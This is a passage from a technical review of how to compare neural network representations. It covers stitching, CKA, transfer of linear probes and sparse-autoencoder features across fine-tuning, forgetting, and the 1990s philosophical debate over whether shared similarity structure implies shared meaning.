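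They considered two explanations. Late layers might keep enough information about the image to replace early ones, if only because the receiver needs just the class. Alternatively, the map might produce activations that the receiver never normally gets but that still lead to the right answer. To test this, they compared the map's output with the activations the receiver normally gets. The output of a map trained on the task was usually further from these than that of a map trained to match them, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

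Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence for the unusual activations. They also compared training the map on the task, as in the procedure above, with direct matching, which uses no labels and chooses the map whose output comes closest to the receiver's normal activations. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then ran the layer-matching test between training runs and within one network, where the correct match for a layer is the layer itself.

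| Method | Same network: ResNet / transformer (%) | Different runs: ResNet / transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching, map trained on the task | 63.8 / 24.2 | 35.3 / 10.0 |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100 / 100 | 66.4 / 11.9 |
| Matching error alone, without stitching | 100 / 100 | 92.5 / 25.2 |
| CKA | 100 / 100 | 96.1 / 34.8 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 / 100 | 19.2 / 18.3 |

When the maps were trained on the task, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Yet when a layer is stitched to itself, the identity map is already a perfect match, and training started from that map. Many stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the original, so small differences may have decided some of these rankings. The result still shows that training on the task can move the map away from a correct match.

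Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from unusual ones, then used it to check the activations that the maps produced. Task-trained maps mostly produced activations that the detector could distinguish from normal ones, often perfectly. But when direct matching gave high accuracy, its activations looked normal.

Direct matching also did well in a repeat of Ding and colleagues' deletion and depth tests on image networks. The rank correlation between its score and the change in probe accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92 in the deletion test and 0.89 to 0.98 in the depth test. CKA's correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.90 in the deletion test. Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had found consistently good, ranged from no significant correlation to 0.99 in the depth test.

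For the robot, direct matching is therefore the better way to stitch. With enough photographs, least squares can recover even a low-variance person signal if the new layer encodes it linearly. The engineers should also check the stitched network on photographs of people, since a failure there could go unnoticed in its overall accuracy.

### Colours, random noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, asked whether stitching can distinguish networks that solve a task using different information. They gave each class of handwritten digit in MNIST its own background colour, so that either colour or shape was enough to identify the class. They trained ResNet-18s on altered versions of these images: one network saw random colours and had to rely on shape, another saw random digits and had to rely on colour, and a third saw only coloured backgrounds.

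Stitching the colour networks into the shape network, using images in which colour and shape agreed, produced a network that was more accurate than the shape network itself. This held at every layer tested. By the usual standard, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape are therefore functionally similar.

The colour networks might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained and tested the map on plain coloured images, with a receiver trained only on greyscale digits. The receiver classified digits with 99.0 percent accuracy on its own, and the stitched network classified colours with 100 percent accuracy at every layer.

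They also replaced the sender with random numbers. For each class they drew one random vector and added noise to it to get 6,000 examples. A map could stitch these clusters into the shape network without loss. It could even stitch a version with more classes into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Sender and receiver | Accuracy, stitched before the third block (%) | Accuracy, stitched before the last layer (%) | Receiver on its own task (%) |
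|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters into ImageNet network | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet network into a network trained on stylized images | 61.5 | 74.3 | 56.2 |
| Network trained on stylized images into ImageNet network | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The birdsong network had learned to recognize ten kinds of bird from pictures of their sound, but in the stitched network its last layer sorted photographs into ten ImageNet classes. The stylized images are ImageNet photographs with their local texture replaced, which forces a network to rely on shape, whereas networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs rely more on texture.

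Smith and colleagues argue that stitching only requires the sender's activations to form well-separated clusters. In a wide layer, a linear map can send ten linearly independent cluster centres to any ten targets, and the labels determine which target each cluster should map to. Accuracy fell when the researchers added more noise to the random clusters, so that the clusters overlapped. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in later layers.

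Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments with plain colours, noise and birdsong are unusual because the map learns a task the receiver was never trained on. These experiments show what a trained map can do, but they do not imply that every successful stitch is spurious. The experiment in which colour and shape agree is closer to normal practice and more relevant to the robot. If everyone in the photographs wears a high-visibility vest, a map can turn the new network's vest signal into the human-shape signal that the old network uses. The stitched network will then do well on people in vests but fail on a person in a dark coat.

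Unsuccessful stitching is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider it useful evidence of dissimilarity, because even a map free to use unusual activations could not make the layers compatible. But Smith and colleagues point out that training may have failed to find a good map. They ran their larger experiments for only 20 epochs, without tuning the training settings, so some of the low figures in the table might improve with longer or better-tuned training.

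### Inputs that the sender represents identically

The vest problem arises because ordinary photographs never separate vests from people. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, generate inputs that can separate them. They start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations are almost the same as for a real photograph. The receiver's original network may still respond very differently to the two images.

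The researchers then train the map on the generated images, using the original receiver network's responses to those images as the target. If both networks ignore the same differences, the map learns a correspondence that also works on real photographs, but if they ignore different things, the targets make little sense and the stitched network does badly on them. Using the photographs' labels as targets would defeat the purpose, because the training would not use the receiver's responses to the generated images.

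One experiment used a CIFAR-10 network as the receiver and four senders: the receiver itself, a copy with a different random start, a network first trained without labels, and one trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. With ordinary stitching, all four looked highly similar to the receiver in the deep layers. With the generated images, similarity declined across the senders in the order listed, and for the last one it quickly fell to chance.

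The method also changed an earlier conclusion about networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Ordinary stitching had suggested that these networks resemble normal ones. On the generated images, pairs of adversarially trained networks were more similar than pairs of normal networks or mixed pairs.

This is an improvement for finding shortcuts, but a low score does not prove that two networks will behave differently in a warehouse. Even the copy with a different random start scored lower than the receiver itself, and the generated images may not resemble anything a camera would record. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their scores against, and they tested only image classifiers.

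### Exchanging only the part that matters

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole layer, so the map only has to produce one workable set of activations for each answer. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) exchanges only the part of the layer that drives behaviour and leaves the rest in place. Most of the experiments use small networks that count. Each sequence shows 1 to 20 objects, and the network must then produce the same number of response symbols.

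The method first learns a rotation for each network that puts the behaviour-driving part of the layer into a few coordinates. An exchange then works like this:

1. Run one network on a sequence with, say, three objects, and the other on a sequence with seven.
2. Overwrite the chosen coordinates in the second network with those from the first.
3. Undo the rotation and let the second network continue.
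4. Check whether it now produces three responses.

Training includes exchanges between the networks, in both directions, and within each network. The within-network exchanges train the rotation to separate the part that matters from the rest. The score is the share of exchanges that produce the expected behaviour, taken from the direction with the lower share.

In recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each symbol, these exchanges needed about four dimensions, while ordinary stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of only two. According to Grant, stitching needs fewer because it can use parts of the sender's layer that do not affect the sender's own behaviour, and because it does not have to handle the natural variation in the receiver's layer.

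Exchanges can also give a different result from CKA. A transformer trained on the counting task recomputes the count from the earlier symbols at every step, while a recurrent network carries it forward in its state. CKA and RSA similarity scores between these two kinds of network were higher than one would expect given how differently the networks count, but exchanges between their hidden states mostly failed.

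The method can also target a single variable. Grant compared the number signal in recurrent networks that had learned different tasks, such as repeating the count, giving its remainder after division by four, or rounding it to a multiple of three. Each network had an identifiable number signal, but the signals did not transfer fully between tasks. The robot's engineers could similarly move only the "person" signal from the new network into the old one while the old one processes a picture of an empty aisle. If the old network then reacts as if someone were there, the signal has the same effect in both networks on the photographs tested. But the exchange relies on newly fitted rotations, so it provides little evidence about the robot's unchanged readout.

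In a more realistic experiment, Grant fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to be either toxic or nontoxic. Exchanges worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one. However, exchanges between two nontoxic models did not work significantly better than mixed exchanges, so the method is not a reliable test for toxicity. It also cannot guarantee that the exchanged coordinates contain only relevant information.

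### Whether two networks use the same algorithm

A mechanistic interpretation describes the algorithm by which a network solves a task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

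To test this, they make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether a network's representation is closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. The score is 1 if its own variant is closer only about half the time, which means the two families are indistinguishable, and 0 if its own variant is always closer.

They tried this on 600 small transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The transformers used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and all were at least 96 percent accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. On a language task of working out who received a drink, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family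 and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for the task.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that link this kind of equivalence to representational similarity. Let *G* be the gap between two interpretations, measured by how far apart their sets of possible implementations are. Let *D* be the error when linear maps predict each network's representation from the other's. Then

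(*D* − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (1 + *L*) ≤ *G* ≤ *D* + *C*₁ + *C*₂ + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω

*C*₁ and *C*₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ among themselves. The other terms come from the assumptions:

- The two networks' outputs differ by at most Δ.
- A small change in a circuit changes the representation by at most *L* times as much.
- The representations reveal the distances between circuits up to an error of ω.
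- At every layer, a linear map can predict the output from the activations and another can predict the activations from the output, with errors below δ₁ in one network and δ₂ in the other.

A large *D* therefore shows that the interpretations differ, provided the δ terms and Δ are small. A small *D* is less informative, because *G* can be as large as *C*₁ + *C*₂ even if *D* and all the error terms are zero. If each algorithm has many very different implementations, two networks with perfectly matching representations could still have different interpretations.

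The assumption that activations can be predicted from the output is strong for the robot. Its readout uses a middle layer, which may encode people even if the network's classes do not depend on them. In that case, no linear map could recover the person signal from the output alone. The stronger that signal is, the larger the δ terms must be and the less informative the bounds are about the networks.

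## How concept readouts fare after fine-tuning

Stitching fits a new map between two networks, but the robot's "person" readout keeps its old weights. Those weights will almost certainly fail on a network retrained from a new random start. They are more likely to work after fine-tuning, which starts from the old network and so may leave the direction that separates people from everything else close to where it was. The engineers cannot use the similarity measures to check this, because the measures ignore rotations.

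### Harmful and harmless rotations

In the worked example with four photographs, rotating the old layer by 90 degrees makes a readout that detected people detect daylight instead, even though CKA is still 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0.

A smaller rotation mixes the two signals. After a turn by an angle θ, the readout's score is

cos θ · person + sin θ · lighting

In that example, each signal is either 1 or −1, so at 30 degrees a scene with a person scores 1.37 by day and 0.37 at night, while an empty scene scores −0.37 by day and −1.37 at night. The robot still classifies all four scenes correctly. Beyond 45 degrees, lighting affects the score more than the presence of a person does, so the robot starts to miss people at night.

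The readout tolerates a much smaller turn if it is towards a high-variance direction. In the robot's four-direction layer, lighting has a variance of 10 and "person" has a variance of 0.5, so after a turn of 12.6 degrees towards lighting, lighting makes up half of the score's variance. Low-variance concepts, which barely affect CKA, are therefore also the most easily obscured by variance from other directions.

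A large rotation can also be harmless. Suppose the layer has a third neuron that was always zero before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning rotates the person direction towards it by an angle θ while the lighting direction stays fixed. The score becomes cos θ · person. At 60 degrees, every score is halved but stays on the correct side of zero. If lighting and floor colour swap directions instead, the person score does not change at all, because a weighted sum changes only when the activations move along its weight vector.

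### Probes for harmful requests

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured both the rotation and its effect on a fixed readout. The study used four base models, which are language models not yet trained as assistants, and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

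For each base model, Tsatsos trained a probe to separate unsafe requests from safe ones and applied it unchanged to both successors. The training data came from XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts use the same alarming words. For example, asking how to kill a Python process is safe, but asking how to kill a person is not. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt left out of its training data.

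The results are in AUC. If one unsafe and one safe prompt are drawn at random, AUC is the chance that the probe gives the unsafe one the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5. The rotation is the change in the "safety direction", which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to that for unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Distilled model: rotation | Distilled model: AUC change | Chat model: rotation | Chat model: AUC change |
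|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes worked about as well as before. Tsatsos repeated the test on 2,474 prompts from other sources: 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, both from a collection called OR-Bench, and 500 everyday instructions. The AUC for separating the toxic requests from the harmless ones that sound harmful changed by −0.015 to +0.053. These results rule out a collapse but not a modest loss. For one distilled model, the XSTest data are compatible with a drop of 0.045, and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the test rounds shared most of their training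 prompts.

Tsatsos built 38 control directions the same way as the safety direction, but from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned most of them about as far as the safety direction, so the effect was not specific to safety. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in all four distilled models.

### Why the angle was a poor guide

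A rotation of 35 degrees does less damage than one might expect, and a simple model gives an estimate. The model treats the safe and unsafe prompts as two clouds of points, each equally wide in every direction. Their separation is the distance between the centres divided by the width of a cloud. If the probe is at an angle θ to the line between the centres, the distance measured along the probe shrinks by a factor of cos θ, while the width stays the same. The old probe should therefore keep a share cos θ of the separation available in the new model, or 87 percent at 30 degrees.

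On the distilled models, the angles predicted that the probes would keep 82 to 86 percent, but they kept 88 to 98 percent. The evidence against the prediction is weak because it comes from four models with wide margins of error. On the chat models, two probes kept more than predicted and two kept less.

The prediction can fail because real clouds are not round and the probe does not lie along the line between their centres. Suppose the robot's photographs show people more often by day, so that the average photograph with a person differs from the average without one by 2 units in the person direction and 1 in the lighting direction. A good readout ignores the lighting. If fine-tuning doubles the lighting activations, the difference becomes 2 and 2, and the line between the averages turns by 18 degrees, but no person score changes. Tsatsos offers an explanation of this kind, in which part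 of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights.

Even if the cosine rule had held exactly, the damage would have been small. For clouds of this shape,

AUC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model reached 0.930. By the cosine rule, the old probe should have reached about 0.886, and it actually reached 0.897. The cosine falls slowly at first, so rotations of this size cost little. At 60 degrees the same rule would predict about 0.77.

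### Stable but wrong

A probe that still works after fine-tuning also keeps its earlier flaws. On XSTest, the probes did much better than the best text-only classifier (AUC 0.728). On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier reached 0.640 and the base models' probes reached 0.669 to 0.840, so one model's probe was only slightly better than the classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful but at most 3 percent of the everyday instructions, so they partly detect an alarming tone rather than harm.

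On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of those harmless requests. AUC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores. If fine-tuning raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more prompts cross the threshold. CKA would not detect such a shift either, because centering removes it. Thresholds also did not transfer between datasets. A threshold that flagged 90 percent of the unsafe XSTest prompts flagged only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

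*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, rearranged the model's representations relative to one another instead of just shifting them all together. With a fixed readout, the engineers can correct a common shift by resetting the threshold, but a rearrangement may require new weights. The robot backs off whenever its score is above zero, so the engineers would have to check that threshold separately even if the AUC had not changed.

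### Gorillas

A closer parallel to the robot comes from wildlife monitoring. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied the image network DINOv3 before and after fine-tuning it to recognize individual gorillas in a collection of 45,232 pictures of 132 animals. The training never used sex labels, just as the robot's network might never have used "person" as a class. A probe could still tell males from females among gorillas it had not seen, with an AUC of up to 0.91.

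The researchers fitted separate probes to the original and the fine-tuned network and compared their weights. The cosine similarity between the weights fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Yet each network's probe still worked well on the other's activations in most layers, and its performance deteriorated only near the output. The cosine exaggerates the change, partly because two probes can have different weights even when they detect the same thing. Tsatsos therefore treats such cosines as a lower limit on agreement. For the robot, the result supports using a readout in the middle of the network rather than one near the end.

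The fine-tuned network also used the information about sex. Pushing the activations along the sex direction changed the best match to a gorilla of the opposite sex for 24 percent of the pictures, compared with less than 4 percent for random directions. But for females nursing an infant, the probe relied partly on the infant. The infant could be a shortcut, like the robot's high-visibility vests, and a probe that transfers well would still rely on it.

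### Dictionaries of features

A probe tests one concept, and someone has to label examples of it first. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of candidate concepts without labels. In one common version, it turns a layer's activations *x* into a code *z* and then rebuilds the activations from the code:

*z* = TopK(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*)), *x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*

*W*ₑ computes one weighted sum for each entry of a large dictionary, and TopK keeps the *k* largest sums and sets the others to zero. *W*_d then adds up the remaining entries' directions. Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Researchers call the entries features and name them after the inputs that activate them most. Each feature is effectively a readout, so applying an old dictionary to a fine-tuned model tests thousands of unchanged readouts at once.

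In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether feature dictionaries trained on base models also work on the chat versions, using three pairs of models. For Mistral-7B, they replaced a middle layer's activations in the chat model with the base dictionary's reconstruction. This preserved 98.85 percent of the layer's contribution to predicting text, compared with 99.01 percent for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The base dictionary explained only 61 percent of the variance in the chat model's activations, though, and the chat dictionary 69 percent. The transfer also worked for a small Qwen model but failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning. The tests on all three models excluded a few unusually large activations, less than 1 percent of the total, that the transferred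 dictionaries could not reconstruct.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) extended the test to six pairs of models and separated the effect of the text from that of the model. Switching from general text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base to the chat model added only 2 or 3 more.

Features can change meaning even when reconstruction remains good. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13 to 17 percent of tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. Since their dictionaries use 100 features per token, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features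 but changes when they are active. Because these were the tokens that had changed most, the typical overlap must be higher.

They examined refusals in Gemma 2 2B in more detail. In both the base and chat models, they picked the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful instructions, and only five features appeared in both sets. They then used each set to approximate the direction that makes the chat model refuse. Removing the chat set's approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100 percent to about 10 percent, while removing the base set's approximation cut it only to about 70 percent. Features from the old dictionary therefore help to control a behaviour that the base model lacked, and labels based on what activated them in the base model would be wrong for the chat model. Part of the difference may come from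 the prompts, though, because only the chat model received them in chat format.

A feature's average activation can stay the same even when the feature starts responding to different things. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed dictionary to a model at each stage of training and defines a feature's drift as the change in its mean activation. Suppose the robot's person feature is active on 200 photographs, all of people, and after fine-tuning it is equally active on 200 photographs of coat stands instead. Its drift would be zero. The study also looks at where each feature is most active, and only that would reveal the problem.

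Dictionary codes can change a lot even when activations seem to change very little. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a late layer, the average cosine between activations before and after fine-tuning was 0.960, compared with 0.557 for the dictionary codes. A cosine of 0.96 still allows a substantial change, since two vectors of equal length would be 16 degrees apart and differ by 28 percent of their length. The codes' lower cosine may exaggerate the change, because a small movement can push a feature across its activation threshold. Separating the two effects would require knowing how much a random activation change of the same size alters the codes.

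### Features that only look new

Fine-tuning might also add concepts that the base model lacked. To find them, researchers use crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has one activation *f* for both models and two directions, *d*_base and *d*_chat, which are used to reconstruct each model's activations. If the length of *d*_base is near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

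Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the standard training method produces many such features by mistake. To keep most features inactive, it adds a penalty proportional to

*f*(‖*d*_base‖ + ‖*d*_chat‖)

This can erase a concept that is merely weaker in the base model. As a simplified example, suppose *f* is 1, the concept has strength *c* in a model, and training picks the length *d* that minimizes (*c* − *d*)² + 0.4*d*. The best choice is *c* − 0.2, or zero if that is negative. A concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model then gets lengths of 0.8 and 0, so it looks new in the chat model.

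The penalty for a shared concept is also the same, *f*‖*d*_base‖ + *f*‖*d*_chat‖, whether the crosscoder represents it with one feature for both models or a separate feature for each. A concept that both models encode can therefore be split into a "base-only" and a "chat-only" feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

One test for false discoveries rescales a chat-only feature to fit each model's activations as well as possible. If the best scale for the base model is near zero, the feature is probably new, and if it is about the same as for the chat model, the base model already had the concept. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features were artefacts. A different training method, which limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their length, largely avoids the problem because splitting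 a concept into two features uses up more of that limit.

Some features still passed the test, including ones for false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing. Fine-tuning can therefore add concepts as well as reuse old ones, but anyone who relies on a standard crosscoder will overestimate how many are new.

### High CKA, different features

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis et al., 2026) directly compares CKA with the survival of dictionary features in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The researchers trained a dictionary on the original model's image representations and applied it to three fine-tuned versions: one with ordinary fine-tuning, one that averaged the original and fine-tuned weights, and one fine-tuned with a penalty on any change in the representation.

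| Model | CKA with the original | Variance the old dictionary fails to explain | Feature overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 128% | 0.19 |
| Averaged weights | 0.83 | 65% | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with penalty | 1.00 | 23% | 0.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, using the old dictionary's reconstruction gave a larger error than leaving it out. Morelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erased about 80 percent of the concepts. But the overlap shows only that the old readouts no longer respond as before. A pure rotation could cause that without losing any information, though the CKA of 0.40 rules out a pure rotation here. A separate study, *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, reports that fine-tuned models became much worse at recognizing concepts outside the new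 task, so some of the loss may well be real.

The last row matters more for judging CKA. A score that rounds to 1.00 may be as low as 0.995, and at that score the two networks' readouts of a single concept can differ by up to 0.1 on the scale used earlier, so weak features could still change. Some of the missing third may be features near the cutoff that narrowly dropped out of the code, so a third of the concepts need not have changed. But a detector built on one of those features would stop responding to images it used to detect.

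Fine-tuned models with equal CKA scores can also differ widely in performance. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, fine-tuned a text-search model in two ways on the same collection of texts, keeping CKA with the original at about 0.83 in both cases. Training on the search task itself caused no statistically significant change in search quality, but training the model to fill in missing words lowered it by 10 points on one benchmark and 13 on another.

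### Starting again from random weights

These comparisons all depend on fine-tuning keeping the old axes roughly in place. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) followed dictionary features through a language model's original training and found that their directions kept changing after their meaning had formed, and settled only late in training. Fine-tuning normally begins after the directions have settled. Training from a new random initialization repeats the whole process, with nothing to keep the new axes aligned with the old ones.

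The available figures differ greatly, although they come from very different models. The activations of Tsatsos's distilled models had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of their base models on the same prompts. For Netflix's recommendation models, trained separately two weeks apart, the average cosine for the same users was 0.013.

A dictionary can still be useful across separately trained models if someone first fits a map between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a linear map plus a constant to transfer dictionary weights between language models of different sizes, and concluded that small and large models have very similar representation spaces. This is good evidence that many features have counterparts in separately trained models, but finding them with the old dictionary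 required the fitted map.

### Which layers and training methods change most

CKA cannot certify a readout, but it helps locate large changes. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, after which the networks did much worse on the first five. CKA between each layer before and after the second task was high near the input and fell towards the output. Resetting the last layers to their weights from before the second task restored much of the lost accuracy, which confirms that these layers were the main source of the forgetting.

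The researchers also fitted a new linear readout to activations from throughout each network after the second task:

| Accuracy on the first five classes | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| After the second task, old output layer | 48% | 59% | 59% |
| After the second task, new linear readout | 80% | 76% | 79% |
| New linear readout on an untrained network | 45% | 42% | 54% |

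Most of the information remained, even though the old output layer could no longer use it properly. The new readout relied more on earlier layers than a readout fitted before the second task had, so the last layers had probably lost some information permanently. For the robot, this is another reason to attach the readout further from the output.

The training method also matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They took models that had become equally good at a new task and compared their representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's. On a version of CKA that counts only pairs of near neighbours, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The models trained by reinforcement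 learning also kept more of their old abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training examples. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already tends to give, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train it to give answers it would rarely have produced. A model they trained by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning forgot no more than that model had.

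They also looked for the best predictor of forgetting in a small image network. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. The distance the activations had moved explained only 52 to 55 percent, so the size of an internal change predicted its effects poorly, as it had with the rotated probes.

More recent work supports the difference between the methods. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that the angles between the original and new feature subspaces were consistently small after reinforcement learning and larger after supervised fine-tuning. Tsatsos had planned to include models trained only by reinforcement learning, but left them out of the main study because they had barely changed, so testing probes on them would not show whether the probes would survive a larger change. Their activations had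 a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002.

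## Whether matching similarity structure amounts to matching meaning

The tests so far show whether information about people survives further training and whether a readout can still extract it, but not what a network's "person" signal is about. Philosophers argued over a version of this question in the 1990s. They wanted to know how to match one person's concepts with another's while preserving meaning, which Churchland (2009), in *Neurosemantics*, calls a perennial problem. The dispute led to one of the first measures of representational similarity.

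### Meaning as a position in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's content, meaning what it is about, is its position in a network's activation space. In one of his illustrations, each face is a point in a space whose axes are features such as nose width, and faces that look alike lie close together. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list some evidence for the idea. For example, people largely agree about which things are similar, and they recognize a word faster after seeing a related one, as we would expect if related concepts lay close together.

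Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that two concepts can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. Networks with different neurons and different weights have no dimensions in common, so "the same position" is undefined. Matching the dimensions by what they mean would require knowing when two things mean the same, which is what similarity of position was supposed to explain.

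Fodor and Lepore also argued that the theory makes meaning holistic. If a concept's content consists of its relations to all the others, what someone means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "lightbulb". They thought this would make communication and language learning impossible.

### Colour networks with different senses

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that meaning depends on relations among points, but they thought one could compare those relations across networks. They listed the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlated the two lists, an early form of RSA. The method works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons.

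They tried it on networks that learned to classify 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The networks received the samples in four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell likened to the sense organs of different species:

| Encoding | Number of inputs | What the network received |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | The intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths |
| Binary | 96 | The same intensities as eight-digit binary numbers |
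| Gaussian | 60 | The same intensities, each spread over five inputs |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's number in the dataset |

The first experiment used five networks trained on each encoding, all with three hidden neurons. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 when both used one of the three light-based encodings, and somewhat lower when one used sequence numbers.

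The second experiment varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten, using only the sequential encoding and a longer version of the real encoding. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for both encodings. Distances in the hidden layers had average correlations of only 0.23 and 0.33 with distances between the inputs, so the hidden layers were not just copies of the inputs.

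Laakso and Cottrell's results are good evidence that networks of different sizes can learn the same similarity structure. The evidence is weaker for networks given different kinds of input. The real and Gaussian inputs were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on light and networks trained on sequence numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason, but they did not test this.

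The shared categories may also explain much of the agreement. If two networks group each colour into a tight cluster and keep the clusters about equally far apart, their distances will be highly correlated however the items are arranged within each cluster.

Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version in 2000, which compared the rank order of the distances. Shea (2003) reports in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that all the networks with at least three hidden neurons were again similar. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to many more networks. Those trained on colours developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour similarity, but in those trained on faces, the relations between categories could vary from one network to another and did not always reflect which faces look alike to people.

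### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, and in 1998 he restated his theory to fit it. In the passage that Shea quotes, a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points, no longer on its position relative to the axes. It also depends on the point's causal relations to "stable and objective macrofeatures of the external environment". So even Churchland did not hold that matching similarity structure is enough for matching meaning.

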